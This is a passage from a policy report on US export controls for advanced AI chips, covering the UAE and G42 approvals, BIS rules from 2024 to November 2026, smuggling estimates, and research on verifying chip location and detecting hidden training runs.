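In the rule, BIS gave the UAE's military support as one reason for the change, citing decades of joint work against Iran and its allies and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also linked the decision to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy toward Iran. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began.

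BIS also argued that the UAE could be trusted. It praised the country's export controls, noted that BIS has its own export control staff there, and cited the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and misuse. It did not discuss the evidence that the UAE had passed on foreign weapons, even though the rule gives the Emirati armed forces easier access to military items as well as chips. The UAE's help against Iran may give it some reverse leverage over the United States.

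Critics thought the United States had given up too much. Chris McGuire, who led the Biden White House's work on chip export controls, called the UAE "a back door for China", according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). He also thought the exports would worsen a chip shortage in the United States. Just Security argued that the limits on Chinese remote access were part of the export licences and ended with them. It also expected the change to make model weights harder to protect, and found no new Emirati security commitments in return. Iran had also attacked data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and the buyer's commitments cannot remove that danger.

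Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and said the new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership* reports that he stressed the need for a "verified" control regime. Earlier in the year, Helberg had told Congress that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about its dealings with China (The National, 2026).

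Al Kaissi may be right that G42's controls are good. G42 has strong commercial reasons to keep Chinese customers off its American chips, at least until April 2027. But the Microsoft agreement and the November 2025 requirements are unpublished, so outsiders can't compare G42's conduct with what it promised. Dent (2026) argues in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* that diplomatic assurances are not enough and that an independent party must verify G42's operations, ownership and partnerships.

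BIS restored some control over remote access with its November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster describes the new licence requirement as an end-use control. The July approvals don't override the end-use controls in part 744, so the requirement probably applies to G42 too. G42 would then have to find out who ultimately owns its large customers, and the US government would have to check G42's answers.

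## Conditions in US rules on AI chip exports since 2024

Most of the conditions on G42's chips are in unpublished documents, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also written conditions into public regulations. It did this for trusted data centres in 2024 and 2025, for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, and for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies in November 2026. Some of these conditions are detailed enough to cover the windows in a server room, but nearly all control who can access the chips or the models trained on them.

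### Vetting data centres in advance

A "validated end user" is a buyer that the US government vets once, so exporters can ship to it without a new licence for each sale. BIS already ran such a programme for other goods in India and China. In October 2024 it opened a version for data centres in countries where AI chips needed a licence, except China and other states under a US arms embargo (*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, Federal Register, 2024).

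An applicant had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers and describe any dealings with organisations on US blacklists. It also had to explain how it would guard the site, control staff access, log activity and keep out equipment from prohibited suppliers. In one of its plans, it had to state how much computing power each intended use would need. BIS then reviewed the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State.

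An approved data centre had to report twice a year on the chips it held, its customers and how it used its computing power. It also had to accept on-site reviews by American officials, to guard against "both the misuse and diversion" of computing resources. On paper, these conditions go further than Golden Sentry, which does not verify how a buyer uses its weapons. An inspector with lists of the planned and reported uses could at least compare them.

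The company's government also had to assure the United States of the "safe and secure use" of the technology, much as governments do when they buy American weapons. But BIS did not explain what "safe" meant. Its examples of conditions for an approval letter all concerned security, access or inspection, such as keeping out anyone who works for a blacklisted organisation.

### The terms of the AI Diffusion Rule

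In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS made this programme part of a much larger scheme. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended chip licensing to the whole world and added a control on model weights. Companies could ship fairly freely to 18 allies. China and other arms-embargoed states remained shut out, and BIS limited how much computing power all other countries could have.

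The rule also split validated companies into two groups, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A "universal" validated user, from the United States or certain allied and partner countries, could build data centres in most of the world with one authorisation. A "national" validated user could come from any country not under an arms embargo, but its authorisation covered only specified locations.

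BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* limited a universal validated user to placing 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the allied countries, and 7 percent in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

Companies without validated status shared an allocation for the whole country. Chips that BIS licensed for them counted against it, according to the agency's answers to companies' questions. There was an exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). That is about 1,700 H200s. Neither the country allocation nor the small-order limit depended on how carefully a company used its chips.

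The security terms were stricter than those for most weapons:

- Outside assessors had to certify every year that the data centre met a high US government standard for cloud security.
- Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either a constant guard patrol or an intrusion alarm system.
- The company had to account for all its chips twice a year, site by site, including any that it had lost, damaged or resold.
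- It had to install ways to detect tampering, and report any theft or loss in transit within 30 days.

The control on model weights covered "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private, that were trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies could store these weights in allied countries, or in secure facilities that allied companies owned or ran elsewhere, but not in China or any other country under an arms embargo. They needed BIS's permission to train a model with that much computation outside the allied countries.

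BIS also tried to stop thieves from copying weights slowly over a network. A company had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface connected to the weights. If an interface was fast enough to copy all the weights within six months, the company had to restrict it to specific functions and review it thoroughly. For one terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, much slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

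However, none of these terms applied to a company that published its weights on purpose. The developer of a model that could help someone design a dangerous virus would have broken the terms by keeping the weights on a device that also held another organisation's data, but not by posting them for anyone to download. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent theft, but it does not stop the developer from releasing a dangerous model.

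Two of the terms concerned the approved company's own conduct. The company needed a record of respecting human rights, or a credible plan to do so. It also had to ensure that nobody used the chips for activities that enable human rights abuses or the repression of democracy. BIS gave censorship, unlawful surveillance and abusive genetic collection as examples.

This is the closest thing to a safety obligation in any of the three sets of rules. It works like the purpose clause in an arms agreement but might have been easier to enforce, since the company had to log usage, keep its records for five years and cooperate with audits. BIS could revoke the company's status if it didn't comply. But the company did not have to test models for dangerous abilities or report accidents involving models.

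### Why BIS never enforced it

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Morrison Foerster attributes the change partly to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The partners' objections are understandable, because the rule capped supplies to more than 120 countries, including parts of Europe, and most of those countries had not broken any promise about chips.

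Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, also objects that the rule pushed allied governments towards suppliers outside the United States. The trade in armed drones shows that this can happen. But in 2025 those governments had no other supplier that could match Nvidia, so the immediate risk was probably smaller than it had been with drones. The rule never took effect in practice, so there is no record of how buyers would have responded.

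A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the rule stayed on the books for another 18 months, and companies had to judge for themselves how much of it they could safely ignore. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The announcement also weakened an older control. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. The Diffusion Rule had amended the same part of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters could argue that the older requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) stated in guidance that the requirement still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule.

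By then the gap had been open for a year. It is unclear how many chips exporters shipped through it, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. BIS said that "bona fide operators" of data centres could keep using and servicing these chips until further notice, but its guidance does not define the term (Holland & Knight, 2026). Conditions are hard to enforce if neither the exporter nor the buyer can tell which ones are in force.

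### What a Chinese buyer of H200s has to promise

The Diffusion Rule excluded China, but in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed to consider exports of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The new policy covers only chip models that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. To qualify, the exporter has to certify facts about the chips, the buyer and the buyer's customers.

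The 50 percent cap applies to each chip separately. An exporter may ship to China and Macau no more than half the total computing power of that chip it has shipped to American customers since launch. If it had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers, the limit would be 500,000. A chip designed only for China, like the cut-down H800, would have no American sales, so its limit would be zero and it could not qualify for case-by-case review.

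The ban on military users and weapons programmes covers remote access as well as delivery, and it also applies to companies on the US list of restricted foreign entities. The exporter cannot directly see who logs in to a data centre in China, so it has to ask the buyer.

In the introduction to the rule, BIS says the buyer will use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures, but the certification sets no minimum standard for them, such as how far up a chain of shell companies the buyer must look. It requires the exporter to obtain a description of the procedures and send it to BIS. The list of remote customers is also weak, because a buyer could hide a customer by leaving it off.

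If the buyer rents out computing power, the limit on passing model weights to undisclosed users also applies to its customers. Those customers must also promise not to give a barred party remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. Without that promise, a military laboratory could use the finished model without using the chips.

The limit on weights is hard to reconcile with the practice of many Chinese companies, which publish their models' weights. Publishing transfers the weights to everybody, including people whom no application could have disclosed. Read literally, the condition would stop a laboratory that rented H200s in China from releasing its model openly without BIS's permission. The H200 rule has no exemption for publication, unlike the Diffusion Rule. But the condition applies only where someone is renting out the chips, so a laboratory that bought H200s solely for its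 own use could publish its models without breaching it.

Laboratory testing is the strictest check in the rule. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee, and it chooses which chips to sample. BIS can disqualify the laboratory at any time, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another.

However, the laboratory checks only that the chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed do not exceed the figures in the application. It cannot test any AI model trained on the chips, because the testing takes place before the chips are used. The rule therefore provides independent evidence about an American company's product, but relies mainly on the buyer for evidence about the Chinese data centre.

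BIS expected the rule to add about 100 licence applications a year. No official figures appear to be public for how many H200s it had licensed by late 2026, or how many of the chips Chinese companies had bought and received. Exporters have to give BIS their American sales figures, but the rule does not require BIS to publish them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether exporters are staying under the 50 percent cap, or whether any buyer has broken a promise.

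### Why renting fell outside export law

Export law mainly covers things that cross a border. When a company in Shenzhen trains a model on chips in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia. BIS had long advised that renting remote access to chips was not an export, and it took a similar view of software. Wiley explains that BIS saw no export when a foreign customer used a program on an American server, as long as the customer could not download the program and did not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

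A Chinese company could rent access to chips it could not buy. A ban on retransfer did not prevent this, because the data centre kept the chips. Weapons exporters rarely have this problem, since an army usually has to possess a weapon to use it.

In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security attached the control to the chips rather than declaring that renting is an export. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on which companies it knows the data centre will serve, regardless of where the data centre is.

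The control also covers later changes of use. If a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve European customers and two years later rents them to a large Chinese company, BIS treats that change as a new transfer, so the operator needs a licence. This rule applies to whoever has the chips, whether or not they promised anything, whereas a weapons buyer's obligations come from its promise to the supplier.

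An operator also cannot avoid the rule by buying servers from a foreign manufacturer. US export law often exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has removed this exemption for chips going to a data centre covered by the rule.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to a BIS press release (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS staff will still have to interpret the text and decide on licences.

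### How much rented computing power needs a licence

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, which is small by the standards of AI companies. The Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders would have let a single buyer import more than twice as much every year without a licence.

A laboratory with 760 H200s, the amount that still needs no licence, would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights began. This rough estimate assumes that the chips work on 16-bit numbers at their theoretical top speed, about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in total. It would take longer in practice because chips never run at full speed for long. The laboratory could train smaller models, but it could not keep up with companies that have tens of thousands of chips.

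BIS counts "linked" data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several buildings. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each rent 500 H200s to Chinese customers are over the limit, while two unconnected operators that do the same are each under it.

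This still lets Chinese companies rent large amounts of computing power in small pieces. That is of limited use for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites would probably make them count as linked. But a company could run a finished model for a great many customers from separate data centres that are each below the threshold, because each site can hold its own copy and answer its own users.

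BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose what an online shop or a social media app shows its users. It said these do not pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day, so the exemption's effectiveness depends on how well the operator knows what its customer is doing.

### Existing data centres and five more countries

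Some data centres were already renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies when the rule came out. Those that want to continue must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Arms exporters make the same threat, and it will be weakest against an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

Operators may dispute whether BIS can demand this, since they were following BIS's published advice when they signed up their Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". The firm also suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds linked sites together. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

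The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion, including smuggling. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Gayed says are monthly and were first due on 1 December. He welcomes the exemption because it favours American cloud companies over their foreign competitors. A Malaysian data-centre company could fairly object that BIS is judging it by its nationality, no matter how well the company checks its customers.

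BIS also warned the governments concerned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse status under US export rules. A government could therefore lose access to chips for failing to police private companies on its territory, whereas arms law mostly penalises a government for what it does with its own weapons.

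The rule also gives manufacturers and packaging companies fewer ways to show that an advanced chip designed by a Chinese company does not need a licence. Without this restriction, a Chinese company that could no longer rent Nvidia chips might have found it easier to have a foreign factory make chips it had designed itself.

BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights and the limits on computing power by country. Gayed reports that the repeal also removed the framework for validated data centres, which would mean that the human rights clause was removed as well. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept an exception for companies that make or store chips. BIS also kept the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

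### What the November rule may do to Chinese laboratories

BIS says the restrictions will "undermine" the ability of Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips. That seems likely for any laboratory that was renting thousands of chips from one operator. The laboratory now depends on that operator getting a licence, and the operator has to declare the arrangement to the US government to apply.

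How much harm this does depends on BIS's decisions. It will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, and has not announced how many it expects to approve. Chinese laboratories can also try to buy H200s for use in China under the January rule. A Chinese company that wants H200s in Shenzhen gets a case-by-case review under that rule, but the other rule presumes denial if the company wants the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, even though American officials would probably find the Malaysian site easier to inspect.

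### Sorting the conditions

The table sorts the conditions by purpose. Some protect American customers or the American lead in computing power, so they are neither security conditions nor safety obligations.

| Condition | Rules | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guards, cybersecurity, staff vetting, tamper detection | 2024 programme, Diffusion Rule | Security |
| Customer lists, chip counts and on-site reviews | 2024 programme, Diffusion Rule | Security |
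| Reports on how the data centre uses its computing power | 2024 programme | Security, but could also reveal harmful use |
| Host government's assurance of "safe and secure use" | 2024 programme | Unclear, because BIS did not define "safe" |
| Limits on computing power by company and country | Diffusion Rule | Security |
| Limits on where companies train large models and store weights | Diffusion Rule | Security |
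| Human rights plan and ban on abusive uses | Diffusion Rule | Partly a safety obligation |
| 50 percent cap and priority for American orders | H200 rule | Neither |
| Ban on military users | H200 rule | Security |
| Ban on work on weapons of mass destruction | H200 rule | Mostly security |
| Know-your-customer procedures and list of remote users | H200 rule | Security |
| Limits on sharing weights and algorithms | H200 rule | Security |
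| Physical security at the buyer's site | H200 rule | Security |
| Laboratory tests of chips | H200 rule | Security |
| Licence for large-scale rental to Chinese companies | November 2026 rule | Security |
| Checks on who owns customers | November 2026 rule | Security |
| Licences for five more countries, with reports on exempt sales | November 2026 rule | Security |

The ban on work on weapons of mass destruction is the hardest condition to classify. Like a safety obligation, it restricts what an approved user may do. But a company that did no such work itself would comply even if it never checked whether its chatbot would help a stranger make a nerve agent.

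The human rights clause comes closer, because it made the company responsible for other people's harmful uses of its chips as well as its own. But it was part of a rule that BIS never enforced and has largely repealed. Neither the H200 rule nor the November 2026 rule contains anything like it.

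## Finding smuggled chips and checking what chips are used for

BIS can enforce most of its chip conditions only if it can find out where the chips are. To enforce a safety obligation, it would also have to know something about what the chips are doing. Nvidia already has software that can identify which country some of its chips are in, but using it is voluntary. Researchers can often tell from a chip's power use whether it is training a model, at least on the small systems they have tested, but they can't tell whether the model is dangerous.

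### How many chips reached China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, has the most detailed estimate of smuggling. It estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

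Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to about 530,000, assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. Second, it multiplied the estimated number of Chinese dealers in banned chips by the number each sells and added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, which gave about 700,000.

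Both figures are uncertain. Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also account for about nine-tenths of the missing chips: a prosecution involving the server maker Supermicro, and the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The rest could be in storage, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

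Earlier estimates are somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) based this partly on 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025. The rough agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for its dealer calculation.

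Trade statistics are a more independent check for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might differences in how countries record goods in transit.

### What prosecutors have proved

The largest American case began in 2026, when prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with Supermicro, including an executive. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company and that most were diverted to China. The indictment gives details for only $510 million worth, which allegedly reached China in April and May 2025. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the men also allegedly deceived inspectors who came to check the servers.

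The other cases are much smaller. In a plea deal over the company Hao Global, the parties accepted that about 1,800 H100-equivalents had probably reached China. The Janford Realtor case involves about 400 chips, and the ALX Solutions case about 1,600. When Epoch AI published its report in April 2026, courts had not yet ruled on most of the allegations it counted. The Hao Global chips make up less than 1 percent of the report's total.

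### What BIS can check itself

BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still not be enough. They consider on-site inspections effective but too labour-intensive for routine use. Inspectors also need to know which chips should be at a site, but BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep an inventory.

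A cheaper option is for BIS to pick a few serial numbers at random and give the buyer a day or two to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy. If a buyer with 10,000 chips has passed on 1,000 of them, a request for 30 random chips has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one that the buyer no longer has. The burden on honest buyers would be small, because data centres already remove chips for repair. However, embassy staff would have to learn to recognise fake chips.

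US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some server shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). The trackers help investigators build cases against particular smugglers, but cover only shipments that authorities already suspect.

### How a chip can prove roughly where it is

Location verification could cover far more chips. The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical outline, describes how it would work:

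1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip, so that the chip can sign messages in a way no other chip can.
2. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a short message, or "ping".
3. The chip signs a reply, and the landmark records how long the exchange took.
4. The landmark repeats this, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, which contains the least network delay.
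5. It converts that time into a maximum distance. The chip must be inside a circle with that radius.
6. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km a millisecond. Suppose a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip after 6 milliseconds. The signal had at most 3 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 600 km. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

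A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km, which includes both Malaysia and Shenzhen, and the delay may just come from a congested network. The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is in the right place than at proving that it was smuggled.

Cables don't run in straight lines, so landmarks have to calibrate their estimates by pinging each other. Research has reportedly achieved a median error under 100 km, including in a European test with 80 landmarks. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) puts the resolution of prototypes for AI chips at a coarser few hundred miles. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but it may not be enough near a border or across the Taiwan Strait.

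The method has other weaknesses:

- A chip can't reply while it is in a crate or a warehouse.
- A missing reply is suspicious, but the chip may simply have broken, or the owner's firewall may have blocked the message.
- A government with enough resources might steal a chip's key or take over a landmark.
- The result does not show who is using the chip. One that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass.

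The cost is modest for an industry of this size. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that pings, backed by physical inspections, would generate useful leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention in the debate. CSET wants a certified third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

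Nvidia's system uses the same principle, with servers that Nvidia runs. According to Tang and Tran, it can indicate which country a chip is operating in but appears to work only on the Blackwell generation. That would exclude the older H200s that BIS may now license for China, even though developers have demonstrated a basic version on the H100. Nvidia's system is also optional for customers, and smugglers have no reason to use it.

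### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some kind of check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version unanimously in March 2026. It was still not law in early December 2026, but its supporters hope to include it in the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip measures for that bill.

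The committee's version might not lead to tracking. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic on-site audits would count as one. Rehman also objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so a buyer could prepare for the visit. Commerce could avoid both problems by choosing pings or unannounced audits, but the bill would not require it to.

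In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, though his account is plausible given what Nvidia has already built.

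Others doubt that tracking would work on a large scale. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little unless you also know about the server and the company around it. This is a good reason to keep customer records as well, but a weaker argument against pings, since BIS would learn something important if a ping showed that a chip licensed for Malaysia was in China.

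### What power, traffic, bills and logs reveal

Four kinds of evidence can help an inspector work out what a chip is doing.

| Evidence | What an inspector can learn | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power draw | Whether a chip is probably training a model, running a finished one or doing other work | Does not reveal what the model is learning |
| Network traffic | Whether many chips are working together on one job | Does not reveal the purpose of the job |
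| Billing and allocation records | Which customer had how many chips, and for how long | The data-centre company compiles them |
| Signed logs | What the chip recorded, with proof that nobody altered it later | Needs hardware that the owner can't tamper with |

An auditor can use billing records to estimate the size of a job by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they reached, and the time they ran. If a customer rents 1,000 H200s for 30 days and runs them at 40 percent of their top speed of about 990 trillion operations a second, the job takes about 10²⁴ operations. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times as many.

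A customer can stay under a limit by splitting its work between several companies, so those companies would have to share information to detect this. The regulator could also lower the limit. Some experts told Tang and Tran that if a customer could split a job across ten clusters, the limit might have to be ten times lower, and it would then apply to more customers who have done nothing wrong.

### Telling training from other work

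Power draw can help distinguish training from inference, which is running a finished model, because training repeats a cycle, often about once a second. In each cycle, the chips calculate intensively, exchange results and update the model. Inference has no update step.

Researchers have tried several ways to detect this difference. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables to avoid relying on the chip's own readings. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe to record the work an operator had declared, then flagged anything that looked different. In *Detecting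 AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single meter for a whole data centre.

| Study | Test conditions | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models, with up to eight chips at a time | 98.2% accuracy, 3.1% false positives | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200, 17 AI models, five-second recordings | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
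| Kimpson | One H200, one very small AI model, 23 hours of recordings | All 188 hidden training sessions detected, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours | Operator did not adapt to the detector |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data only | At least 96% of undisguised training detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs detected over a day |

These are good results for such a new field, but none of the physical tests used more than eight chips, while large companies train on thousands. Encouragingly, Rahman and Tajdari found disguised training easier to detect when several chips worked together.

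A false-positive rate of 3 percent also means that most alarms will be false when forbidden training runs are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs are forbidden runs. Even if the detector catches all 10, it will flag about 30 of the 990 permitted jobs, so three out of four alarms will be false. Inspectors would need a second way to investigate, or would have to wait for repeated alarms from the same job.

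The methods Gargiulo and Kulp tested for disguising AI training cut its speed by 28 to 69 percent. In the data-centre simulation, the only disguise that evaded the detector was varying the amount of work in each training step. Small-scale experiments suggested that an operator using it would need 93 to 267 percent more computing power to train an equally good model. Needing that much more computing power might deter a company racing its rivals but be acceptable to a government that wanted one secret model.

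Kimpson's approach has a different weakness. Inspectors have to record the declared work on the operator's own chips, and if the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal. In one test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 honest ones was enough to hide one kind of training completely, with no sign in the system that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to watch the recording being made and later test the detector with training they had started themselves.

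Measuring how much hidden work took place is harder than detecting it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested Nvidia's A100 and found that power draw alone puts only a weak limit on hidden work. In the worst case, power draw could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster number format. The limit fell to about 6 percent if inspectors could re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions.

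Readings from the chip are cheaper than probes, but the owner controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume hardware that prevents the owner from altering the readings and signs them before they leave the machine. According to Kimpson and colleagues, that hardware does not exist yet. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looked for signals that would be useful even if an inspector could trust neither the chip nor the computer around it. Timing and memory delays gave some indication of how busy a chip was, but an inspector would want to know much more.

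### Why a harmful run can look ordinary

All these methods identify a type of calculation, and the same type can serve different purposes. One laboratory might train a model on protein data to design vaccines, and another might use the same program and the same number of chips to make a virus more dangerous. The two runs could have almost identical power traces and bills, because they differ only in the data and in what people do with the result.

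In some runs of Kimpson's experiment, the chip went through all the steps of training but threw away every update, so it never produced a trained model. The detector flagged those runs just as it flagged real training, so an alarm showed only that the operator had done something it hadn't declared.

Inference is even harder to judge. A chip does much the same work whether it is used to answer a student's question about network security or to help a criminal break into a hospital's network. Telling these uses apart requires reading the conversation or testing the model. The amount of computing power used doesn't settle the question either. Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount.

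An exporter can at least check whether a customer's request fits its stated business. For example, it should question a small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips. However, Avellar and Grunewald rate this kind of check as low in effectiveness because a determined buyer can set up a company with a plausible business.

### Privacy, trade secrets and backdoors

The privacy objection to location checks is fairly weak. A ping carries no customer data and reveals only a broad area, as rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* points out, and BIS often already has the data centre's address.

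Monitoring what chips are used for is more intrusive. To detect a computing job that a customer has split up, cloud companies might have to compare payments, identities and usage patterns across many accounts. Tang and Tran expect this to affect mainly lawful users such as academics and start-ups. Some of the experts they consulted replied that a sensible limit would apply only to very large clusters, but it would have to be lower to catch split jobs.

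Companies also worry about trade secrets. Rahman and Tajdari argue that their method avoids this problem because it never reads a model's weights or training data. A fast power probe is riskier, because attackers in earlier research cited by Gargiulo and Kulp used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even users' text. But Gargiulo and Kulp's own detector worked nearly as well with only one in every 256 measurements, so inspectors could record far less detail, and the recordings would probably reveal less.

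Part of the argument about backdoors concerns functions that might be added later. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has responded that they contain no "kill switches". Checking a chip's location by ping doesn't require one. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group that supports the bill, says that the bill forbids such functions. But the passage it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring them, which would not stop a manufacturer or a later law from adding them.

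Some supporters of location checks want chips to do more than report where they are. The technical outline suggests that chips could slow down or switch off after failing repeated checks. rebuilding.tech proposes chips that stop working properly unless the owner renews a licence, though it says some functions would take years to develop securely. Like the altered rocket launchers in Ukraine, such chips would enforce a condition automatically. But a false alarm could shut down an honest customer's data centre, and anyone who stole the controls could shut one down deliberately.

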